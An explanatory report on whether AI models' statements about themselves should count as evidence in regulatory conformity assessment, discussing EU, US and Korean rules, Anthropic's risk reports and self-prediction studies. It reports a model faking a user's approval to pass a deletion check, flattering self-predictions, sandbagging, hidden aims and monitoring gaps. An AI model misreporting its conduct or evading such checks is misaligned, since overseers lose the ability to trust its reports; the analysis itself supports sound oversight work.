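# What weight regulators should give an AI model's statements about itself in conformity assessment

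## What is an AI self-report, and what is conformity assessment?

An assessor is checking a language model that a company wants to sell to employers for screening CVs. Employers may not sort applicants by ethnicity, so the assessor asks the model whether it treats applicants differently on that basis. The model answers that it does not, and that it considers only skills and experience.

That answer is a self-report, a model's own statement about its behaviour, aims, past actions or internal states. The check is part of a conformity assessment, the procedure that shows a product meets legal requirements before anyone sells or uses it. Regulators developed the procedure around toys, machinery and lifts, which cannot report on themselves as a language model can. How much weight a self-report deserves depends a good deal on how the model came to hold the view it reports.

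### How a model learns to describe itself

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developer first pretrains it on an enormous amount of writing. The model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a word, and after each prediction an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct continuation more probable. After pretraining, the model can continue almost any document, such as a recipe, a court judgment or an interview with a robot in a novel. It doesn't have a settled character yet, so if it is asked whether it discriminates, it may well reply in the voice of a recruiter.

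Further training then turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers collect examples of good answers and train the model to imitate them. They also have people or other models score its answers, and adjust it so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The *System Card* (2026) that the AI company Anthropic published with its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes both the pretraining and the further training. The pretraining text came from the internet, other datasets and the output of other models. The further training aimed to produce an assistant that behaves according to the values in a document Anthropic calls Claude's constitution.

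An assistant also learns to answer questions about itself. If the scorers prefer "I assess every candidate fairly" to "I don't know", the model learns to write the first sentence whether or not its rankings are fair, because nothing in the basic procedure compares the sentence with the rankings. The two may still agree if the developer also trained the model to rank fairly, but that agreement doesn't require the model to have checked its rankings. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the simple example of a model correctly calling itself "a transformer-based language model" because it learned the phrase in training, without inspecting its own architecture.

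The company that builds a product on the model can also shape its answers through the system prompt, a set of instructions the model reads before each conversation. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 more willing than recent Claude models to follow system prompts that told it to assert things it knew were false, when it judged the harm to be low. An assessor questioning a CV-screening product would therefore want to read the product's system prompt first.

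Even a model's doubts about its self-reports may be learned. When Anthropic had another model interview Mythos 5.1 about its circumstances, 93.9% of the responses included the caveat that Mythos 5.1 might be answering positively only because of its training. Anthropic suggests that the training data may have contained discussions of this problem, and does not attribute the caveat to advanced self-awareness. Three copies of the model read a draft of the chapter, and all three objected to a passage in which Anthropic denied that the model's worry was evidence that training had shaped its answers in this way.

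### Five kinds of self-report

The CV-screening model's "no" is a prediction of its conduct. It concerns a disposition, a stable tendency to behave in a certain way under given conditions, and it covers applicants the model has not yet seen. Such predictions bear most directly on legal requirements, since rules on discrimination, accuracy and robustness all concern what a system does. They are also the easiest to test, and in early tests models have predicted their behaviour poorly. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations and found a correlation of 0.04 between prediction and behaviour, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The models gave more flattering answers when asked about themselves ("would you...") than when asked about AI agents in general.

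A model may instead give an account of a past action, such as that it has read all 300 applications or that it rejected one applicant for lacking a driving licence. Such accounts matter for record-keeping and for investigating complaints, and logs can often confirm or refute them. They can be false. In one case from Anthropic's offices, a safety check required the user's explicit approval before a deletion, and Fable 5.1 satisfied the check with a quotation that the user had never written. Anthropic's monitoring found behaviour of this general sort in under 0.01% of the completions it screened. Logs are less useful when the account includes a reason. They can show that the model rejected the applicant, and perhaps that she had no licence, but not that it rejected her because of the missing licence.

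Statements of aims or values ("I am committed to fair hiring") are less closely connected to the law. Most product requirements concern what a system does, and a CV screener with admirable stated values can still rank candidates unfairly. *Don't Ask* (2026), a study of numerical self-ratings, cites a finding that the personality self-reports of models trained as assistants are stable and human-like but dissociated from behaviour. Aims become relevant when a regulator worries that a model will behave well under test and pursue something else afterwards, which is mainly a concern with the most capable general-purpose models.

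Reports of internal states differ in how much they matter to conformity assessment. Anthropic asks its models how they feel about their situation, and Mythos 5.1 rated its sentiment at 4.41 on a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral. Product requirements are unlikely to depend on that number. But if the CV screener attaches confidence levels to its rankings, recruiters will use them to decide which rankings to review, so the accuracy of these levels affects human oversight. And if a model says it believes it is being tested, the test may not have measured its ordinary behaviour. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) sets a demanding standard for calling such reports introspective. Among other things, the report must be accurate, and a change in the internal state must change the report.

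The newest kind of self-report is a model's comment on its developer's safety documents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of misalignment risk, the risk from models acting against their developer's intentions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and the review took 24 minutes. Claude first disclosed its conflict of interest as a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models. It called the assessment largely faithful, but found one section "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that Anthropic had fully redacted an informative incident. Anthropic called the criticisms fair.

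A comment like this could bear on whether a provider, the company that develops a model and places it on the market, has documented the model completely. It is a self-report in the strict sense only when the document is about the model making the comment. The August report was about Mythos 5 itself. For the later *System Card*, Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to review the company's assessment of a successor, Mythos 5.1, so that review was not a self-report in this sense.

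### How conformity assessment works

*Compliance and Enforcement in the AIA through AI* (Micklitz and Sartor, 2024) traces the model behind the EU's AI rules to the "New Approach" of 1985. Under that approach, legislation sets out what a product must achieve, and technical standards supply most of the detail on how to achieve it.

A toy for small children, for example, must by law not shed parts they could choke on, and a standard describes how to test for this. The manufacturer runs the tests and compiles a technical file with the design, the materials, an analysis of the hazards and the test reports. If it has followed standards that cover all the relevant requirements, it may carry out the assessment itself, which is called internal control. If suitable standards do not exist, or the manufacturer has departed from them, a notified body must examine the design and a specimen. Notified bodies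 are independent organisations that member states designate for this purpose. The manufacturer then signs a declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for the claim that the toy meets the requirements, and puts the CE mark on the toy. Public authorities can afterwards ask for the file, buy the toy in a shop and test it, and order a recall.

The EU AI Act adapts this sequence for AI systems it classes as high-risk, with self-certification as the dominant route. Micklitz and Sartor emphasize the word "demonstrating" in the Act's definition of conformity assessment. A provider must comply and also show that it complies. For example, a CV screener might be fair even though its provider cannot prove it. The model's answer to the assessor cannot make the screener's rankings fairer, so it can only be used as part of the proof.

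Conformity assessment often appears alongside audits. An audit examines a system, its records or an organisation's processes against stated criteria, and is normally done by someone outside the team responsible. Auditors differ in independence and access, and having one does not guarantee the other. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written on behalf of the evaluation organisation METR, assessed the same part of the August report as Claude did. The METR reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. The reviewers were still more independent than Claude, the model under assessment, but they had less access, because Claude could search Anthropic's internal messages.

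A safety case is an argument, where an audit is an examination. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define it as an argument, set out step by step and backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it. Typically the developer writes it, a third party reviews it, and a board or a regulator uses it to decide. It has four parts, which for the CV screener might look like this:

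- Objective: equally qualified applicants from different ethnic groups get through at rates that differ by no more than a set margin.
- Argument: the reasons for believing that the system stays within that margin.
- Evidence: the test results that support those reasons.
- Scope: office jobs in one country, with CVs in one language.

The reader assumes the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. A developer who wanted to cite the model's "no" would have to explain which claim it supports and why, which is harder than including it in an appendix. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence on how well safety cases work, and that critics think they can give false assurance.

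### Admissibility, weight and sufficiency

Asking whether a self-report "counts" runs together several questions that lawyers keep apart.

Evidence is admissible if an assessor may consider it. If a procedure accepts only measurements of the rankings a system produces, the model's "no" is inadmissible, and the assessor does not consider whether it is true.

Weight is how far a piece of evidence should change the assessor's conclusion. If training has taught the model to deny bias, it will answer "no" whether or not it is biased, so the answer should barely change the conclusion. Statisticians express this with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the answer is if the claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false. An admission of bias would usually carry more weight because the model was trained not to make one, although a leading question can distort an answer in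 either direction. In Anthropic's interviews, Mythos 5.1's ratings of its own situation differed by an average of 0.69 points on a seven-point scale depending on whether the interviewer led it towards positive or negative answers.

Sufficiency is whether all the evidence together is enough for the decision. A large, careful test on English-language CVs may carry great weight and still be insufficient for a product that will also screen CVs in French.

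Corroboration is evidence from a separate source that supports or contradicts a statement, and it can raise or lower the statement's weight. For the CV screener, the obvious source is a test using pairs of applications that are identical except for names suggesting different ethnic backgrounds. The test supports the model's answer if the system ranks the two applications in each pair alike, and otherwise leaves little reason to believe it.

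Asking a model the same question repeatedly does not corroborate its answer. Anthropic ran about 25 interviews on each of 41 questions and scored the consistency of Mythos 5.1's positions at 7.53 out of 10, where 8 means essentially the same position each time. Claude Opus 5, a sister model, made the same substantive points. Shared training would produce this agreement whether the points were true or false, so a second model from the same developer adds little independent evidence.

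### Two layers of self-attestation

Self-attestation is a regulated party's own declaration that it meets a requirement, such as the toy manufacturer's declaration under internal control. Regulators have long experience of deciding when to accept these declarations. A model's self-report is different because it comes from the product itself. A provider that signs a false declaration risks fines and recalls, but regulators cannot fine a model for a false self-report.

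However, the provider's statement can contain the model's statement. Suppose the provider's staff ask the CV screener the ethnicity question 500 times in different wordings, receive 500 denials, and record the result in the technical file under "bias testing". They have measured only what the model says about itself, because they never had it rank any applicants, but the entry looks like a measurement with a perfect score. A notified body that reads the summary without the method could easily mistake it for behavioural evidence, and under internal control no notified body reads the summary at all.

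Providers already publish model statements in their safety documents, and the known examples do so openly. Anthropic included Mythos 5's review in the *System Card* as "an experimental source of additional assurance". It printed the instructions it had given the model, made clear which model had written the review, and answered the reservations one by one. Readers can therefore see whose statement it is and discount it accordingly. There is some reason to do so, because in a separate test Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them. But it was the first model since Claude Opus 4.7 to show this bias, which suggests that Mythos 5, which wrote the review, did not have it.

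The provider of the CV screener could also openly list the 500 denials as answers from the model. It would still be claiming in its declaration of conformity that the product meets the requirement, and it would be responsible for that claim whether it had tested the rankings or only asked the model about them.

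## Do current AI rules let a model's own statements count as evidence?

The main AI laws of the EU, California, New York and South Korea contain no provision on a model's statements about itself. Most of these laws list documents and test results that a provider must produce and let it add others, so such statements are admissible more or less by default. Their weight depends on who reads the file and what else the law requires in it.

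### Who assesses a high-risk system in the EU

The EU AI Act identifies high-risk systems through two lists. Annex III lists uses such as recruitment, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. Annex I lists existing product laws, such as those on toys, lifts and medical devices. AI covered by these product laws is high-risk if it is either the product itself or has a safety function in the product, and the law requires an outside assessment of that product. Article 43 determines who carries out the conformity assessment.

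The CV screener falls under employment in Annex III. Under the original wording of Article 43, reproduced by activemind.legal, every Annex III use except biometrics follows internal control, which means the provider assesses its own system. A company that sells facial recognition can choose its procedure only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the common specifications that can replace them, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. Otherwise, it must use a notified body. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

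| System | Who assesses it | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| CV screening and most other Annex III uses | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, standards fully applied | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, standards missing or only partly applied | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device | Whoever the product's own law designates | 2 August 2028 |

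The dates come from the AI Omnibus, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review (2026), it postponed the Annex III duties from 2 August 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a guide to the changes, puts the delay at 16 months for Annex III uses and 12 months for regulated products. The Omnibus also amended Article 43, and the European Commission warns that its online text doesn't yet include the amendment. A provider choosing a procedure should therefore check that text against the Official Journal.

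One reason for the delay was that the harmonised standards were late. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them in 2023, and they missed the original deadline of April 2025. The first draft, on quality management, went out for public comment in October 2025. A finished standard has legal effect only once the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, after which authorities presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the requirements it covers.

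When a standard is missing, the toy manufacturer and the provider of a facial recognition system must go to a notified body. The CV screener's provider still assesses itself, with less guidance on how to test. The Commission can extend the notified-body procedure to other Annex III uses, but until it does, the first outsider to see the CV screener's file may be an official investigating a complaint.

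A standard could also settle much of the question of whether self-reports count as evidence. CEN and CENELEC are working on a standard about bias. If it prescribes measurements of the rankings a system produces, a provider following it would not need the model's denial that it is biased.

### What the technical file must contain

Annex VI sets out the internal control procedure, and Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the text. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the Act's requirements. It then verifies that its design and development process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation.

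Annex IV requires the provider to document the system's purpose and design, the data, any pre-trained models from other companies, human oversight and risk management. The provider must also describe how it tested the system and which metrics it used for accuracy, robustness and potentially discriminatory impacts, and include test logs and reports dated and signed by the people responsible. Article 9 requires the provider to test the system before sale against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it has defined in advance and that suit the system's intended purpose.

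A test with paired applications fits this scheme. The metric could be the difference in how often the system shortlists the two versions of an application, and the threshold could be one percentage point. But a provider could also define the metric as the share of answers in which the model denies bias, set the threshold at 99%, and report that the system passed.

A count of the model's denials is a weak metric because it doesn't measure rankings. Annex IV requires the provider to explain why its performance metrics are appropriate for the particular system, and it is hard to see how a provider could justify this one. This requirement is probably the closest the high-risk rules come to limiting the weight of a self-report. Under internal control, however, the provider itself decides whether its explanation is good enough.

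Data protection law gives the provider little excuse for asking the model about bias instead of measuring its rankings. Even before the Omnibus changes, the Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to process data on ethnicity where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists an extension of the legal basis for such processing among those changes. A test that only swaps the names on invented CVs requires no data on real applicants' ethnicity.

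Self-reports can also enter the file less obviously. Suppose the CV screener's provider built it on another company's general-purpose model. The provider must describe that model, and the simplest way is to attach the developer's system card, which may contain interviews with the model. Those interviews would then be part of the screener's documentation, even though the model interviewed did not have the screener's system prompt or any further training the provider added.

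A model's statements about itself can also enter the assessment as explanations. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe, where applicable, the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. If the CV screener writes a sentence of reasons for each rejection, the provider will naturally present those sentences as an aid to human oversight. They are also self-reports, and no provision specifically requires the provider to test whether the stated reasons were the real ones.

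A provider that disguises a model's self-reports as measurements runs some risk of a fine. Giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to an authority or notified body that has requested it can lead to a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover. A file that openly labelled the model's denials as its own answers would be weak evidence but would probably not mislead anyone.

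### What a notified body can demand

The procedure for biometric systems involves more scrutiny. The European Commission's *Annex VII* page describes an examination of the provider's quality management system and another of the AI system's technical documentation. Surveillance of the quality system continues after approval.

The notified body starts by examining the documentation the provider has filed. It gets full access to the training, validation and testing data where its task requires this, by remote connection if necessary. It may require more evidence or more tests, and if the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself. It can get access to the trained model, including its parameters, only if it needs that access to assess conformity, has exhausted all other reasonable means of verification and gives reasons for its request.

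Annex VII does not restrict the type of "further evidence" a notified body can request. The body could ask for transcripts of interviews with the model, or question it while running its own tests. The provisions on testing still favour behavioural evidence. If the notified body is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must run its own, and nothing in the annex allows it to waive them because the system gave a reassuring answer.

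Interpretability evidence is harder to obtain. Reading a model's activations normally requires access to the model itself, which Annex VII allows only as a last resort. A notified body that distrusted a model's denial and wanted to compare it with the internal computations would first have to show that data, documents and behavioural tests had not settled the matter. Some researchers argue that the law already demands more than outside assessors can verify, and a property such as a hidden aim would be very hard to assess under this procedure.

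EU courts apply a general principle of unfettered evaluation of evidence and judge evidence mainly by its reliability. If a dispute over a model's conformity reached them, they would most likely admit the model's statements about itself, and the parties would argue about how much weight to give them.

### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

Hidden aims and deliberate deception are mainly a concern with the most capable general-purpose models, and the EU has no conformity assessment for these. Their providers do not sign a declaration of conformity, apply a CE mark or deal with notified bodies. They have separate duties, which began to apply in August 2025. The duties are heaviest for providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. These providers must evaluate their models with standardised protocols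 and state-of-the-art tools, and must conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour.

The Commission's AI Office supervises these providers. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Orrick notes that the Omnibus expanded the Office's enforcement role.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail on how to comply with the EU AI Act. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply. Its chapter on safety and security covers a model's propensities, such as a tendency to deceive, as well as its capabilities. It suggests evaluating both with methods such as question-and-answer sets, practical tasks, red-teaming, studies of how much a model helps human users, and model organisms, which are models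 that researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw.

An interview with a model could perhaps count as a question-and-answer set, but evaluators normally use these sets to test knowledge. They can check a model's answers on virology against a key, but they have no key for whether the model has a hidden aim. The Code also requires evaluations to be valid as well as reproducible, and a well-trained assistant's denials are highly reproducible but not necessarily valid.

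The Code's provisions on elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full capabilities, are more directly relevant to self-reports. Signatories must use techniques that minimise the risk of underestimating a model and the risk that the model deceives its evaluators. The Code's example of such deception is sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. The techniques include giving the model more computing time, better tools and better prompts, and training it further on the task.

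Suppose an evaluator asks a model whether it could guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, and the model says it could not. Recording that answer without further testing would not comply with the Code, because the model may be wrong about its abilities or may be hiding them. The evaluator must try hard to elicit the ability and can report a low capability only if those attempts fail. This limits the weight of a self-report more clearly than any other rule discussed here, though only by implication and only when the model denies a dangerous ability. If the model said it *could* help the novice, the risk of underestimating its abilities would be a reason under the Code to investigate.

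Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model, which must include random samples of the inputs and outputs from the relevant evaluations. An official can then see whether an "evaluation of deceptive tendencies" involved observing the model at work or only asking it whether it deceives people. The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions, such as when a model is similar to one that has already proved acceptably safe.

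### The United States and South Korea

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and places most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and state the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. The law does not specify what evidence an assessment must use, so a company could base part of one on interviews with the model.

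SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which include a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The definition excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it, and covers only deception that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It would be odd for a developer with this duty to accept the model's own assurance that no such incident had occurred.

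The law also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. If a company announced that its model had no dangerous aims, relied mainly on the model's answers, and turned out to be wrong, a court would have to decide whether relying on those answers was reasonable. The court would then be deciding how much weight to give them, which no legislature has yet done.

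As amended, New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's SB 53, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while SB 53 generally allows 15 days. Neither law mentions models' statements about themselves, but developers could include them in their published assessments under either one.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, applies to the CV screener more directly, because it counts hiring decisions among "high-impact" uses. A company offering high-impact AI must manage risks, provide for human supervision and keep records of what it has done. It must also prepare to explain the system's results and the main criteria behind them, as far as technically possible. A company might meet this last duty by having the model generate the explanations. The Act encourages outside certification but doesn't generally require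 it, so there may be nobody to check these explanations against the rankings.

### Claude's review of Anthropic's risk report

No law requires a developer to publish a model's comments on its own risk assessment, but Anthropic has done so. Its August 2026 *Risk Report* includes Claude's review in the section on misalignment, directly after the overall risk assessment. The review takes up about two of the report's 186 pages.

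Anthropic's argument in that section has eight main claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (the ability to undermine oversight without leaving signs) and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic does not know about. None of the eight is about what the models say about themselves. Claude's review comes after the conclusion and checks whether the document is faithful to what the company knows, but it is not a step in the argument.

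Two of Claude's criticisms concerned the quality of Anthropic's evidence. The Next Web reported that Claude pointed out repeated failures in a mechanism the section relied on to keep certain data out of training, and that some evaluations had leaked into the training data. A model trained on a test may have learned to pass that particular test. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary on the document, thezvi (2026) raised the related worry that a company that knows how it will measure alignment will tend to manage the measurement, and noted that Claude's review raised it too.

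Claude also reported that the decision to raise Anthropic's risk rating from "very low" to "low" had been "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. It argued that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version of the incident that had been redacted in full. Anthropic replied that addressing the first two criticisms in more detail would have been worthwhile with more time.

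Anyone with access to Anthropic's records could check most of these criticisms, including whether the data mechanism failed repeatedly and, from internal messages, whether senior staff disagreed. This makes the criticisms more like a tip from an employee than a statement about the model's inner life. They were also unwelcome to the company that trained the model, so training alone is less likely to have produced them.

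Claude's favourable verdict, that the section was candid and largely faithful, deserves less weight. If Mythos 5 had a hidden aim, it would have had a strong reason to approve a document that rated the model's risk as low, and a few moderate criticisms would have made its approval more convincing. Claude disclosed its conflict of interest, which was honest and useful to readers, but the disclosure did not remove the conflict.

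The verdict is also only partly a self-report. The misalignment section mainly covered two models, Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable internal model that Anthropic calls Model 2. The reviewer of Model 2 was a closely related model with much the same training.

An outside human reviewer would not have had this conflict. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance, can request an external review of the risk reports, but according to thezvi it had not done so.

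Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic drew on its models' answers less obviously. Its system for monitoring internal use of Claude has gaps, including some simple ways to switch the monitoring off. Anthropic asked several models, including Mythos 5 and Model 2, to guess the system's most important weaknesses, and according to thezvi, none of them mentioned these gaps. This could mean that the models didn't know about the gaps, which would be reassuring. But a model that knew about them and hoped to use them would also have left them out, so the answers are evidence of ignorance only if one already believes that the models weren't hiding what they knew.

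Anthropic got better evidence about the monitoring from a METR staff member, who attacked the system and found several new vulnerabilities, though none as severe as those Anthropic already knew of. The staff member was at least searching directly for weaknesses and had no reason to hide them.

Anthropic's definition of misalignment makes self-reports even harder to use as evidence. The company defines misalignment as a latent property of a computation inside the model, one that could influence the output and that a reasonable person who fully understood it would find, for instance, unethical or clearly objectionable. The computation need not be observable. Under this definition, a model could answer every question about its aims sincerely and still be misaligned, because it might have no access to that computation.

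### Interviews in system cards

Anthropic publishes longer interviews with its models in its system cards, mostly to assess the models' welfare. The card for Claude Mythos Preview, released on 7 April 2026, also drew on findings from Eleos AI Research, an outside group that studies whether AI systems might have interests of their own. Interviews are a reasonable way to investigate welfare, since there are few other ways to do it, but a provider could not make them evidence of conformity just by copying them into a technical file.

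The card's list of corrections shows that, one day after publication, Anthropic removed a quotation it had attributed to Mythos Preview, because the words came from an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also corrected the Eleos findings in two places to match the latest version of that group's report. Anthropic fixed these errors quickly and openly, but it had misattributed the quotation even though it made both models. An outside assessor would have had little chance of spotting the mistake, because related models often sound alike. An assessor who accepts a self-report as evidence therefore needs a record of the model version, system prompt and question that produced it.

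Regulators gain little from treating the frequency of Mythos 5.1's caveat about its training as the model's own estimate of how much weight its answers deserve. A regulator who believes the caveat should discount the interviews however often it appears, and one who does not believe it already doubts the model's statements about itself.

### What METR's reviews relied on

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's safety documents, and its descriptions of its evidence show what an outside evaluator finds useful. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of the report and other materials for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerned Claude Opus 4.6. METR judged that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, but that further analysis would help in some places.

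METR had somewhat more material for its review of Anthropic's February 2026 report on the automation of AI research. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (METR, 2026) lists five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and the company's replies to more than two dozen questions. METR published this update as well as its original review, and the update anticipates revisions that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report. An exchange like this gives some assurance because the evaluator can follow up on a vague answer and the person answering can look things up, but it still depends heavily on the company's word.

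This dependence was even greater when METR (2026) evaluated Mythos 5.1 before its release. METR called the assessment preliminary and based it mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire about the model's capabilities and the factors affecting control, and an interview with a staff member. METR also ran a few of its own tests over ten business days, with access to the model's written reasoning. One required the model to do open-ended research and write a report. Anthropic had the chance to edit METR's summary before publication.

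The interview in that list was with a person. METR could have asked Mythos 5.1 how good it was at AI research, but gave it research tasks instead. That was clearly the better use of ten days for assessing capability. An assessor interested in the model's aims would have had a harder choice, because it is less obvious which task would reveal them.

METR had much better access for its November 2026 reviews. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had a private version of the August report and extensive other non-public data. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

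The public cannot fully check how METR reached its conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain about it.

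## Can a model predict how it will behave?

When the CV screener denies being biased, it is making a prediction about its own future rankings. Because it will produce those rankings, it could conceivably have information about them that an outsider lacks. Early experiments gave this idea some support, but they tested much simpler predictions than an assessor would need.

### Early signs of self-knowledge

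In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) defined introspection as gaining knowledge from one's internal states that the training data does not supply. To test for it, they asked models about their own hypothetical answers. A typical question was what the second character of the model's answer would be if it had to continue the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji". If the model would continue with "Togo", the correct prediction is "o". The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning first.

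At first, the models did about as well as if they had always guessed the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned the models, training them further on 30,000 examples of their own behaviour. In the conference version of the paper, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-4o's accuracy on unfamiliar datasets rose from 32.6% to 49.4% after this training.

A model could improve in this way just by learning patterns from the examples. The researchers therefore trained a second model on the first model's behaviour and compared the two models' predictions of that behaviour. Llama 3 70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted Llama's, although GPT-4o was generally more capable. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour with further fine-tuning, its predictions changed too.

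*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out a weakness in the comparison between models. Two models may differ in their training data or in what they learn easily, and such differences could explain the advantage without any introspection. Binder and colleagues also found that their models struggled to predict properties of long outputs such as stories, and that the training did not improve performance on related tasks.

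*Tell me about yourself* (Betley and colleagues, 2025), another early study, examined the kind of tendency a regulator might care about. According to the summary in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, the researchers fine-tuned models to behave in specific ways, such as writing insecure code, and the models could then describe this behaviour ("The code I write is insecure"). So a model can sometimes report a tendency it learned in training. But a tendency that researchers instil on purpose is probably stronger and more uniform than, say, a CV screener's slight preference for certain names.

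### Asking about the model and about AI in general

*Strangers to Themselves* (September 2026) tested predictions much closer to those an assessor would want. Blandfort used six small and medium-sized models and three larger ones: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. He tested each larger model both with and without reasoning before it answered, which made twelve entries in total. The study did not include Mythos 5 or Mythos 5.1.

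The nine evaluations covered demographic bias, factual knowledge, giving in to a mistaken user, choosing wrong answers to earn points, lying under pressure, misusing tools under pressure, breaking an airline's booking rules, handing customers over to human staff, and extreme acts such as blackmail.

The evaluation of giving in to users shows how the method works. The model answers 20 multiple-choice questions in each of several academic subjects. After each answer, a user insists that a different option is correct, and the researchers count how often the model abandons a correct answer. This gives a rate for each subject, perhaps 10% in algebra and 40% in law. Separately, they ask the model how many times out of 100 it would change its answer in such situations.

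The score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. A model scores well if it predicts higher rates for the subjects in which it gives in more often, even if all its predictions are too low. If it predicts the same rate for every subject, it scores zero.

Twenty questions give only a rough measurement, so even a perfect predictor would not reach a correlation of 1. For each model on each evaluation, Blandfort estimated the noise ceiling, the highest correlation that the noise would allow. The averages exclude results that were too noisy or hardly varied.

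A model could score well without any special knowledge of itself. For example, it might correctly predict that it gives in more often on law than on algebra, but if most AI models do the same, it could have learned this from text about AI models. Blandfort therefore asked the models the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". If a model has special knowledge of itself, its answers about itself should predict its behaviour better than its answers about AI agents do.

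| Source of the prediction | What the source was shown | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | A description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | A description of the situation | +0.16 |
| The model, about itself | The exact test items | +0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | The exact test items | +0.28 |
| Other models, each about itself | The exact test items | +0.35 |
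| Other models' measured behaviour | Nothing, as nobody asked a question | +0.53 |

Seeing the exact items helped the models considerably, but asking them about themselves did not. The gap between +0.24 and +0.28 is small enough to be chance. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did, probably in part because averaging several answers cancels some of their errors. Each model's answers also matched other models' behaviour (+0.25) almost as well as they matched its own (+0.27).

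Noise does not explain these results, because models typically reached only about a quarter of the noise ceiling even with the exact items in front of them. Models also made no special use of their own records. When Blandfort showed models their measured rates in other situations, the models' predictions reached +0.19, while Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst with the same records, reached +0.28.

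A regulator could skip the questions and look up how similar models behave, as the figure of +0.53 might suggest, but this works only where models resemble one another. Blandfort recommends something like this where direct measurement is impossible. Models tend to find the same academic subjects hard, so other models' scores predict a model's factual knowledge very well (+0.83). Models differ most in when they break the airline's rules, and there other models' behaviour was no help at all (−0.09). The model's own predictions from the exact items were hardly better (+0.11), so an assessor has little choice but to test the model.

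### A bias towards flattering answers

The correlations don't measure whether the predicted rates were too high or too low overall, and they were too low. Models that saw only a description of the situation predicted rates an average of 19 percentage points below the measured ones, and 42 points below for misusing tools under pressure.

Part of this gap appeared only when the question was about the model itself. On the six evaluations where a high rate meant harmful behaviour, models predicted rates 15 points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. On factual knowledge, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves. Blandfort added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it deserves a little less confidence than the main findings, which came from analyses specified in advance.

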